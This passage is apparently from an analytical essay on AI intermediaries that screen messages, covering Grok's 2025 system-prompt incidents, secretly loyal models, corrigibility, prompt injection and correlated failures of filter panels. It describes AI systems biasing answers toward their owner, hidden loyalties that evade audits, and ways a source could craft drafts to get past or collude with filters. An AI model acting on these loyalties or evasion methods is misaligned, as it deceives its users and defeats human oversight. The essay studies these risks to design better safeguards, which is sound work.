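If new tactics make up more than a fifth of the manipulation that people now face, the updated filter protects them better than the original, even though it misses 60% more messages on the old test. In that case, the old test alone would make the update look like clear drift, and a rule that automatically restored the original would leave people worse off. Reviewers therefore need to keep adding new tests while keeping the old ones.

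This works only when somebody knows which messages are manipulative. Suppose the original filter warned readers about 60% of the source's arguments for letting digital minds own land, and the latest version warns about 30%. The source may have shifted the filter toward its own view, or the filter may have become better at recognizing sound arguments. The reference copy shows that the filter has changed and which messages the two versions treat differently, but people still have to decide which version is right.

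They could find out more by training two copies of the original, one with the source's messages and one without. If warnings become rarer only in the first copy, the source's messages caused the change. Even then, the source may have taught the filter something true, as the pamphlet did with the abolitionist neighbours.

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a profile of a user's preferences and tries to update it when the user really changes, but not after a passing or ambiguous remark. The system stores what it learns from each exchange separately from the lasting profile. An intermediary could similarly hold back a proposed change until people or models that don't depend on its source supported it. The intermediary's problem is harder because a user can usually say what he prefers, while nobody has that authority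 over whether digital minds should own land.

Training meant to update only the filter's knowledge of tactics might also change its moral judgements. Feng and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in many unrelated ways. So reviewers would have to test the filter's moral judgements after every update, including updates that seem purely technical.

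They would also need an unaltered reference copy. If the developer holds both versions, it can replace the original as easily as it can retrain the filter. An outside body could store the original and run the comparisons itself if the developer had to submit every new version before release.

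## How xAI changed what Grok tells its users

A developer that can correct an intermediary can also turn it against its users. In 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly caught it giving answers that seemed to serve Musk or his politics. People on the social network X ask Grok to explain the news or check posts, so it acts as an intermediary between them and what others have written. xAI bought X in March 2025, The New Arab reports. The company therefore controls both which posts people see and what Grok tells them about those posts.

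xAI can change Grok's answers by retraining the model or by editing its *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. Editing the prompt is much easier. One employee can add a line of text and affect everybody who uses the chatbot.

### An instruction to ignore critics

In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had added the instruction without asking anyone and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Babuschkin said xAI removed it once people pointed it out. He also said Musk was never involved, though outsiders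 have only the company's word for this.

If someone had asked Grok that week who spreads the most misinformation on X, it could have searched as usual, dropped every article that criticised Musk or Trump, and answered from the rest. Each sentence of the answer might have been true, and the user wouldn't have known that anything was missing.

Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system working, because xAI left its prompts open and users had found the problem quickly. He had a point, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. xAI didn't confirm this, and a change in Grok's search results might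 have had the same effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for openness about these other methods of control.

### Unrequested replies about South Africa

On 14 May, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had repeatedly amplified. It brought this up when one user asked about a picture of a dog and another asked about a baseball player's performance. When users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject.

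xAI announced on 16 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May, against the company's guidelines and values. This person had got round the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have a team watch for problems around the clock. It didn't identify the person or explain exactly what they had changed.

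The rest is inference. In some replies, Grok claimed that it had instructions to treat the theory as real, but a chatbot can make up its instructions. On 15 May it also cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general, and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust as well. If so, the edit probably had an effect that whoever made it didn't want. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

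People noticed the change within hours because it was crude. If Grok had promoted the theory only when asked about South African farms, many users might have taken this for an ordinary answer.

### Old instructions in July

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said that a software update had unexpectedly restored retired instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then experimented with the instructions to find which lines had caused the behavior.

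xAI concluded that three lines in Grok's instructions had led it to go along with whatever users had already written, including hate speech. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the lines. Grok was told in one that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and in the others to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

By xAI's account, nobody had told Grok to praise Hitler. Two of the three lines sound like harmless advice about style. A controller can evidently do a lot of damage without meaning to. Grok also insulted Turkey's President Erdoğan, and eWeek reports that Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation and that a court restricted access to the chatbot's content.

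### Searching for the owner's opinion

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after these posts. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, with an answer of one word. Before replying, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict and found that 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

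The system prompt didn't mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok was inferring from its ownership that it should consult Musk's views. xAI largely confirmed this in a 15 July statement, which Willison quoted. The company said that when users asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's model it should find out what the company or Musk had said, "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the prompt to discourage this, and The Decoder reports that it also promised to fix the underlying model.

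This may be the most worrying of the four episodes for anyone planning a trusted intermediary, even though it did the least visible harm. An official who knows her minister's opinions may shape her advice to fit them without being ordered to, so an investigator looking for an order will find nothing. Grok at least displayed its searches. xAI had released the model without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), so outsiders had little evidence of whether the company had looked for behaviour like this.

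In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed users for manipulating it with their prompts. He may have been right, since leading questions can get many chatbots to flatter people. But users couldn't check without knowing how xAI had trained the model.

### How far a biased assistant moves people

None of these incidents shows that Grok changed anybody's mind, but experiments with other systems suggest that it could have. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025), Americans formed opinions on political topics and divided a city's budget while talking to a chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. People tended to move towards the chatbot's bias, even when they supported the other party. Those who knew more about AI seemed less affected, but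 the link was weak.

The researchers measured these changes during the experiment, so the results don't show how long the changes last. Even if they fade, that matters less to a controller, because its users come back every day.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied a longer exposure. In 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions, such as the criminal investigations into Trump, but did not change which party they identified with. An algorithm that only maximises engagement might have the same effect, so this doesn't show that anyone at X wanted the result.

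Users who switched the algorithm off didn't move back to a similar extent. It had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. xAI's quick reversals may have a similar limit. Restoring an old prompt restores Grok's earlier answers, but someone who unfollowed a newspaper because of what Grok said under the changed prompt may never follow it again.

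An ordinary user who asks about a topic twice could not detect a subtler bias. Suppose an unbiased assistant sides with a tax proposal in 50% of its answers, and a secret change raises that to 60%. Telling the two versions apart at three sigma takes about 440 answers from each. A research group could collect the new answers in an afternoon, but it would need to have saved the old ones before the change.

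### Loyalties that nobody can read

A controller that wanted to avoid discovery would put the bias into the model's weights rather than the prompt. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses an extreme version, in which a few people build AI systems that appear to serve a company or a government but are secretly loyal to those people. These systems could then help design their successors and pass on the loyalty. The report is about seizing power, and a secretly loyal intermediary could help with that by keeping warnings about the people it serves from reaching anyone else.

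A model with a hidden loyalty to its controller would be a case of co-optation, and it could behave well whenever people were likely to be watching. Grok 4 is different because xAI says its deference to Musk was accidental, and anyone could read its searches.

If a filter betrays its users on one message in 10,000, an auditor who tests it with 3,000 random messages has only a 26% chance of triggering a betrayal, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The auditor would also have to recognise the betrayal. If the filter misbehaves only after a particular phrase that the auditor doesn't know, random testing might never reveal it. The student model that named wolves mainly when its instructions called it ChatGPT is a mild example.

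Auditors can do better by inspecting the training data and the weights and by questioning the staff. Someone has to put a hidden loyalty into a model, and in a large company that person might need help from colleagues who could report it. But as AI systems do more of the work of building AI, fewer colleagues would be able to notice.

### People who want the filter

A controller doesn't have to deceive its users if they ask it to block certain ideas. Some writers on AI safety expect such blocking to become common in religious and political communities, and think AI will make it easier and more tempting.

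Parents who want to raise a child within one worldview have to read the books and vet the friends, and some outside ideas still get through. An AI could write as many good novels as the child wants, teach every school subject without mentioning evolution, and read every message before the child does. Suppose a child would otherwise see ten messages a day that challenge that worldview, or about 65,700 over 18 years. If the parents miss one in a thousand, about 66 get through. If an AI misses one in a million, more than nine in ten such children would never see one.

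If AI systems learn to produce extremely persuasive or addictive material, unfiltered contact with the outside world could be dangerous for a child, so these parents would also have good reason to filter it. The AI doing the filtering could handle the family's dealings with outsiders too, so the family would give up less by living apart. If medicine greatly extended human life, the elders who set the rules might stay in charge for centuries.

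Many people may not want their beliefs to follow the evidence. An optimist would reply that they would if they thought carefully, and that most of them will eventually meet an honest chatbot that cares about them. But a believer who hears that a very capable AI has found his faith unfounded can conclude that the AI is faulty and switch to one that agrees with him. Companies will probably compete to sell it to him. His community may also filter out the honest chatbot, because it looks much like any other outsider trying to change somebody's beliefs.

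Dai's idea is to first work out which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable. This might help here, since AI systems could then correct bad reasoning without imposing a conclusion. But some people will judge any such method by whether it threatens their beliefs, and may reject it for that reason, however good it is.

An adult who asks for a filter for himself both controls it and is served by it, but he only controls the one he sets up for his daughter. She never chose the filter, and it may also hide from her that other people live without one. A law could require every filter to leave some route out, such as a confidential line to a teacher or doctor, but it would also have to stop the filtered source, or anyone else with something to sell, from using that route.

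### Obedient intermediaries and stubborn ones

Making an intermediary resist new instructions can block corrections as well as abuses. If Grok had held firmly to a rule about weighing all relevant sources, the February instruction might have had no effect. But xAI also used the prompt to stop Grok from searching for Musk's opinions, and a model that ignored new instructions would have gone on searching.

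AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or switch it off. The main argument for corrigibility is that developers will make mistakes about values. Suppose a company trains an assistant never to write erotica, and the assistant concludes that human sexuality itself is wrong. If the assistant is corrigible, this belief is a nuisance until somebody retrains it, but a very powerful system that resisted correction might try to change people to fit that belief.

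The main argument against corrigibility is that whoever does the correcting may be selfish or cruel. Some critics also doubt that corrigibility is much easier to build than good values, because an AI that must not manipulate the people correcting it needs to know what counts as manipulation, a problem Dai and Christiano couldn't settle. Defenders reply that today's systems need only a simpler rule, such as following legitimate instructions and not interfering with retraining. That seems right for a chatbot, but it is less reassuring for an intermediary that must tell its controllers about a superhuman source, because every report influences them.

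Whether a stubborn or an obedient intermediary is better depends on how likely bad values and misuse are, and how much harm each would do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developers have got an intermediary's values seriously wrong, which would do 100 units of harm if nobody could correct it, and a 10% chance that its controllers will misuse it, which would do 200. The stubborn intermediary then does 30 units of harm on average and the obedient one 20. If the chance of misuse is above 15%, the stubborn one is better. These numbers are invented, and the calculation optimistically assumes that controllers notice every error and that nobody can misuse a stubborn intermediary.

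The chance of misuse also depends on the source. A source that can't get past an obedient intermediary could instead persuade the intermediary's controllers, who may be easier to persuade, to give the order. An obedient intermediary is therefore no safer than the people who command it. Giving the intermediary fixed values would prevent this, but if the source had shaped those values during training, fixing them would also prevent people from correcting its influence.

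People can get some of the benefits of both by making some changes easier than others. They could let almost anyone responsible for the intermediary pause it or restore a version that has already passed review, but make any new instruction wait a week while outside reviewers check it. Under this rule, the old instructions that came back in July might never have gone live, and if they had, xAI could still have removed them at once. The rule would be a nuisance when the source invented a new trick and the intermediary urgently needed a new instruction, but people could then pause all messages from the source until the review ended.

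The intermediary could also refuse to help deceive its users while still letting its developers retrain it. A dishonest controller would then have to retrain the model, which takes longer than editing a prompt and probably needs more people. The refusal wouldn't stop a controller who owns the model and answers to no one.

### What published instructions reveal

After the May incident, xAI began publishing the prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X on GitHub. The 2025 record suggests that publishing prompts helps with only some kinds of control.

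| Episode | Cause, according to xAI | What outsiders could read at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February, critics of Musk and Trump ignored | A line that an employee added | The line itself |
| April, softer answers about Musk and Trump | None given | A prompt that had reportedly not changed |
| May, "white genocide" replies | An unauthorised change to the prompt | Grok's own unreliable account of it |
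| July, antisemitic posts | Retired instructions that an update brought back | Published prompts that lacked at least one of the lines |
| July, searches for Musk's opinions | The model's own reasoning about who made it | The searches, but no instruction |

The open prompt clearly showed users what was wrong only in February. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that July's line about offending people who are politically correct didn't appear anywhere in the published history. This omission is especially awkward because xAI had already promised to publish everything. Willison recommended that xAI update the public collection automatically whenever it changes a live prompt, because its manual process clearly wasn't good enough.

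Automatic publication still requires users to trust the company that runs it. An outside inspector with access to xAI's computers could check that the published prompt is the one in use. The inspector could also record every version of the weights, so that a change like the one The Decoder suspected in April could at least be detected. Working out what such a change does is much harder than reading a sentence about Musk in a prompt.

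Publishing a filter's instructions can also help the source evade the filter, because the source can avoid any signs of manipulation the instructions list. People could publish the rules about whom the filter serves and show the detailed tests only to inspectors.

### A legal duty of loyalty

A lawyer owes her client a duty of loyalty, so she can lose her licence for secretly working for the other side. Lawmakers could impose a similar duty on companies that run AI intermediaries, forbidding them to put their own interests, or their owner's, ahead of the interests of the people who rely on the intermediary.

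Such a duty is meant for cases like the February instruction. Grok's users wanted to know who spreads misinformation, and the instruction put protecting the company's owner ahead of their interests. A court might not care much whether Musk had ordered it, because a company can be responsible for what its employees do. The antisemitic posts fit less well because they served nobody at xAI. The complaint there would be carelessness, which calls for a separate duty of care.

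Disloyalty would often be hard to prove. A judge could read the February instruction, but would struggle to tell whether the softer answers in April came from disloyalty or an honest attempt at balance. As with the lawyers who went easy on Goldman Sachs, there would usually be several possible reasons for the leniency.

Individual users would also have little reason to sue. If a biased assistant costs ten million people ten cents each, the total is a million dollars, but no one will go to court over ten cents. A regulator would have to bring the case. As with the deposits Christiano proposed, the less often anyone could prove the harm, the larger the penalty would have to be.

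Governments may enforce this duty poorly when they have something to hide. A state that can punish a company for disloyalty to its users can also threaten the company into making the intermediary loyal to the state. An independent court would make this harder. The duty also protects people least when the stakes are highest, since a group that has used secretly loyal AI systems to take over a government needn't worry about a lawsuit.

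### An intermediary under the user's own control

The philosopher Seth Lazar anticipated much of this in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024). He imagines a billionaire buying the company behind the reader's AI companion and instructing every copy to secretly nudge its user towards conservative views. Companies can do this because the companion runs on their computers and its personality depends on instructions they can change.

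As an alternative, Lazar proposes "attention guardians", AI agents that work for their users and choose what those users see online. Today's platforms guess what a person wants from what he clicks on, which requires constant surveillance and picks up his bad habits along with his considered wishes. A guardian could ask him instead. If he told it he wanted to read about politics without getting angry, it could look for posts that fit, and explain its choices when he disagreed with them. It might even be "modestly paternalistic", as long as it was open about this.

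He also describes "universal intermediaries", which would carry out a person's wishes across all the software they use. He warns that whoever shapes how these intermediaries behave would in effect govern their users. He thinks the danger would be much smaller if capable agents could run on people's own devices, under the users' full control.

Running the model on the user's own computer would solve a good part of the Grok problem. No xAI employee could slip a new line into its prompt, and a new owner couldn't change it remotely. The user could keep the old version as long as he liked, and compare it with any update before installing it.

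But he would still get the weights from a developer, along with any loyalty hidden in them. Owning the computer wouldn't enable him to inspect billions of numbers. He could choose a model from a developer with no connection to the source, though millions of people might choose the same one (a problem covered in "Whether several intermediaries fail independently").

The model would also have to fit on his computer, while the source might run in a large data centre, so a private intermediary could be perfectly loyal and still be badly outmatched. Anthropic's employees got worse prices when a smaller model represented them, and most didn't seem to notice. Renting a stronger model from a company would narrow the gap but give the company back much of the control that Lazar wants to take away.

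Lazar mentions two further obstacles. One is prompt injection. A command hidden in a message could make an assistant that sorts someone's email forward all of it to a stranger. Asking the user to approve each action would prevent this, but would remove much of the benefit of having an assistant. He also expects the big platforms to stop people's agents from browsing their sites, which would leave guardians to work mainly on open networks such as Mastodon.

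Local control determines who gives the orders, and it works best for an adult who wants to hear things he may not like. It would also give the father who screens his daughter's messages a better tool, since no company or regulator could see what he had told it to hide. Lazar accepts that governing ourselves isn't enough and that people also have to coordinate. For a child, that coordination would have to include someone outside the family who is allowed to ask what the filter leaves out.

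## Whether several intermediaries fail independently

A user who suspects his attention guardian has a hidden loyalty could run three guardians from different developers and see only the messages that all three let through. Suppose each guardian misses 5% of harmful messages. If their misses are independent, 0.05³ of harmful messages will reach him, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose a tenth of each filter's misses have a common cause, such as a type of argument that none of the filters understands. All three miss those messages, which make up 0.5% of the harmful ones. Each filter also misses about 4.5% of the rest independently, so the share that gets past all three is

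0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452³ ≈ 0.51%

This is about 40 times the figure for filters that fail independently, and adding seven more filters with the same weakness would lower it only to 0.50%. The one-tenth figure is invented, but software engineers have measured how often separately built systems fail together.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who can't tolerate a software failure sometimes have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions at once and use the majority's answer. This is called N-version programming. People expected it to be very reliable because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

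The researchers gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and asked each to write the program alone. The program had to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. They then ran every version on 1,000,000 more tests and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a well-tested reference program.

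Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in geometry. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved students from both universities, so separation didn't prevent them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. Filters whose developers never meet could likewise fail together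 if some manipulative arguments are hard for everyone to recognise.

### The dispute and a repeat with AI programmers

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested programs written as a casual classroom exercise. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults.

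In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the critics had tested for independence. Their own programs were also more reliable than those in the critics' studies that had published failure rates. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

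Knight and Leveson had never claimed that voting was useless. On average, one of their programs failed on 0.07% of the tests, while a group of three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. Given the programs' individual failure rates, groups of three would have failed more than 600 times less often than single programs if the failures had been independent. So the extra versions were well worth having, but anyone who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the benefit.

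Testing the whole group directly would avoid assuming independence, but takes a lot of tests. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that three filters jointly miss no more than 0.0125% of harmful messages, a tester would need to run about 24,000 harmful messages through them without a joint miss. For an aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation gives three billion hours of testing without a failure.

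*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

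Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Filters could fail together for a similar reason, because their developers also need a definition of manipulation. If three companies trained their filters on the same published list of manipulative tactics, all three filters would miss whatever the list left out.

### How often AI models are wrong together

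*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so replacing every filter in a panel with a better one may make the filters more likely to share mistakes.

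A filter that can only block or pass a message has just one way to be wrong about it, so what matters here is how often the filters are wrong on the same message, rather than how often they agree on the wrong answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured something closer to this and found that all 67 models in a large pool failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small number of events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

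Chen also proves that how often each pair fails together does not determine how often the whole group does. Suppose three filters each miss 5% of harmful messages, and each pair has 0.5% in common. All three miss that 0.5% if it consists of the same messages for every pair, but no message gets past all three if each pair misses different messages in common. A report that gave only the figures for pairs would be identical in both cases. For the maths problems, Chen estimated that a standard model based on pairs predicted a joint failure rate of 2.1%, less than half the actual rate.

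At least one model got each of 79 science questions right when they came with multiple-choice options, but when Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Some of the apparent diversity in the multiple-choice version may have been luck, because when dozens of models guess, one will probably guess right. For the same reason, a panel may rarely let a harmful message through only because one of its filters blocks messages at random.

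A standard formula, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to AI models, converts a correlation into the number of independent votes that a group is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models estimating quantities. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could not raise this above 1.7.

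Counting every vote equally can make a panel worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. If a panel of five includes three near-copies of one model, the copies can always outvote the two unrelated members, though together they provide little more information than one model does. Giving each family of models a single vote would fix that.

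It is less clear how much people gain by choosing filters from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share somewhat more errors, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did not detect a difference in shared error between models of the same family and other models. Hidden traits spread less in training between models with different ancestry, as the experiments with animal preferences showed, but unrelated models can still get the same questions wrong.

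A completely different kind of safeguard may help more than another filter, even if it is worse on its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different circumstances from existing ones over techniques that merely fail less often. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful messages. Adding a better filter that misses only 3% still lets 3% through if the first filter misses all of those too. Adding a crude check that misses 20%, independently of the first filter, lets only 1% through. The crude check might be a rule that no plan takes effect until people have tried it on one street. It doesn't depend on anybody understanding the source's argument, so it could still work when the source is far more capable than every filter on the panel.

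### How many filters have to object

People who use several filters also have to decide how many must flag a message before it is blocked. The table compares the rules for three filters that each miss 5% of harmful messages and flag 5% of harmless ones. The filters flag harmless messages independently of one another.

| Rule | Harmful messages let through, independent misses | Harmful messages let through, a tenth with a common cause | Harmless messages blocked |
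|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three may block | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 14% |
| Two of three must object | 0.73% | 1.09% | 0.73% |
| All three must object | 14% | 13% | 0.0125% |

Under the any-one rule, where a single filter can block a message, about one harmless message in seven never arrives. Suppose one message in a hundred is harmful. If the filters' misses have common causes, changing from the two-of-three rule to the any-one rule stops about 0.6 more harmful messages in every 10,000 and blocks about 1,340 more harmless ones. The any-one rule is then better only if letting a harmful message through is at least 2,300 times as bad as losing a harmless one. If the misses were independent, 1,900 times would be enough. Shared errors therefore weaken the case for the any-one rule, because some harmful messages get past every filter.

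Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied this choice with 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject things like factual claims and computer programs. Asking one model three times and taking a majority vote helped very little, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes. Between open models from different families, the underlying correlation averaged about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model, an infinitely large majority would still be wrong at a rate of

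Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a number. With 95% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, this is about 1.7%.

Their results suggest that people should start by setting the number of votes required according to how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with always using a majority, this reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on the researchers' scale, even when errors were assumed to be independent. Accounting for shared errors reduced it further, to 50.77.

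Another approach is to treat any disagreement as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the two disagreed. This works on a railway because trains can wait. A city that reads a superhuman source's advice once a month can also wait when its filters disagree, but it can't safely wait if it needs the source's instructions every minute to keep its power on.

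### What a source has to do to win over a panel

The error rates above come from questions that nobody chose to fool the models. A source that wants to deceive people can choose which messages to send. If 0.51% of its harmful drafts would get past all three filters, and it has copies of the filters to test them on, it needs about 200 drafts on average to find one that works. If the filters' misses were independent, it would need about 8,000. A superhuman mind could presumably write either number quickly, so people would have to keep it from testing drafts on the filters and, where possible, from learning the filters' decisions.

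When a source selects messages in this way, unanimous approval can be worse evidence of honesty than a split vote. Suppose five filters each pass an honest message 80% of the time, independently. The source has found an argument that fools all five, and it uses that argument in a quarter of its manipulative messages. Each filter independently passes the remaining manipulative messages 10% of the time. All five filters then approve 33% of honest messages and 25% of manipulative ones, so unanimity is almost no evidence of honesty. A vote of exactly four out of five is much stronger evidence, because it occurs for 41% of honest messages and only about 0.03% of manipulative ones. Li and Hai point out that this reversal can happen when errors on bad cases are more strongly correlated than errors on good ones.

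The voting rule also determines how many intermediaries the source has to corrupt. In the council example from the discussion of bribery, a source that would pay 100 for silence could offer an intermediary a bribe worth 60. If any one of three intermediaries can stop a plan, the source has to split that money among all three, so a reward of 20 each is enough to match the bribe. If two must object, the source needs to bribe only two, and the reward has to be 30 each. If all three must object, bribing one is enough, and the reward returns to 60.

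If every intermediary can block a plan, good plans also become easier to stop. A rival of the source, or someone who wants to extort money from an honest source, then has to corrupt only one intermediary.

Persuasion works differently, because the source doesn't have to divide a budget among the intermediaries. Suppose it has a 30% chance of persuading each one, independently of the others. It then wins over a majority of a three-member panel about 22% of the time, which is modestly better than relying on a single intermediary. If the chance is 60%, it wins a majority of three 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Once the source is more likely than not to persuade each member, enlarging a panel that decides by majority makes it less safe. The any-one rule still helps, since the source would persuade all ten members of a panel only 0.6% of the time. But that calculation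 also assumes independence, and an argument good enough to persuade nine careful readers will probably persuade the tenth.

### Separating supervisors and keeping them apart

Dividing oversight among several supervisors can reduce what each has to offer in a corrupt deal. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models self-interested regulators who each do part of the job of overseeing a firm and can offer it corrupt deals. It shows that dividing the job can make collusion easier to prevent and leave society better off. The result holds when the regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever private information it has.

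For example, one intermediary on a council could check a plan's facts while another looks for emotional pressure. If neither knows what the other has found, neither knows how much its own silence is worth to the source, so an intermediary that wants to be sure of a deal has to ask for little in return. But a source far more capable than both could tailor its offer to each of them, and Laffont and Martimort's result doesn't cover every kind of offer.

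In a related model, Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that splitting regulation between two regulators reduces the firm's gains from private information, but also makes production less efficient than it would be under one. An honest source might face a similar loss of efficiency if its message has to satisfy two intermediaries with different requirements.

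All of this fails if the intermediaries collude. Suppose the council offers a reward of 20 to whoever warns it first. If the source bribes each intermediary separately, it has to pay each of them more than 20 to keep all three silent, which costs it the full 100. But if the three bargain as a group, they can share a bribe worth 60 and give up only one reward of 20. To prevent this, the council would have to pay 60, the same as with a single intermediary.

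AI intermediaries may be hard to isolate from one another. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents communicated with one another during an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Copies of one model might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself.

Choosing the panel at random after the source has sent its message would help. Suppose the source has already captured 10 of 30 intermediaries, and the council picks three. The chance that all three are captured is 3%, and the chance that at least two are is 25%. This method adapts the random assignment that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. It works only if the source can't reach the panel after the draw and the 30 intermediaries aren't copies of a few models.

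### When a safeguard makes the eventual failure worse

Even a panel that rarely fails could leave people worse off if they rely on it more because it rarely fails. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a general argument of this kind. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

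1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to decide which premise is false.

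An intermediary can make deception less likely and still leave people with a higher expected loss if they then take larger risks. Suppose a city reads a source's plans without an intermediary. There is a 10% chance that one of the plans deceives it, but the city is cautious and would lose only 10 units, so the expected loss is 1. An intermediary cuts the chance to 2%. After some quiet years, the city dismisses its own engineers and lets the source run the power grid, so it would now lose 100 units if deceived. The expected loss has doubled to 2. The intermediary reduces the expected loss only if the city would lose less than 50 units from a deception.

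If a city wrongly assumes that its three filters fail independently, it may believe that only one harmful message in 8,000 gets past them when the true figure is about one in 200. It will then probably trust the filters with far more important decisions than it should.

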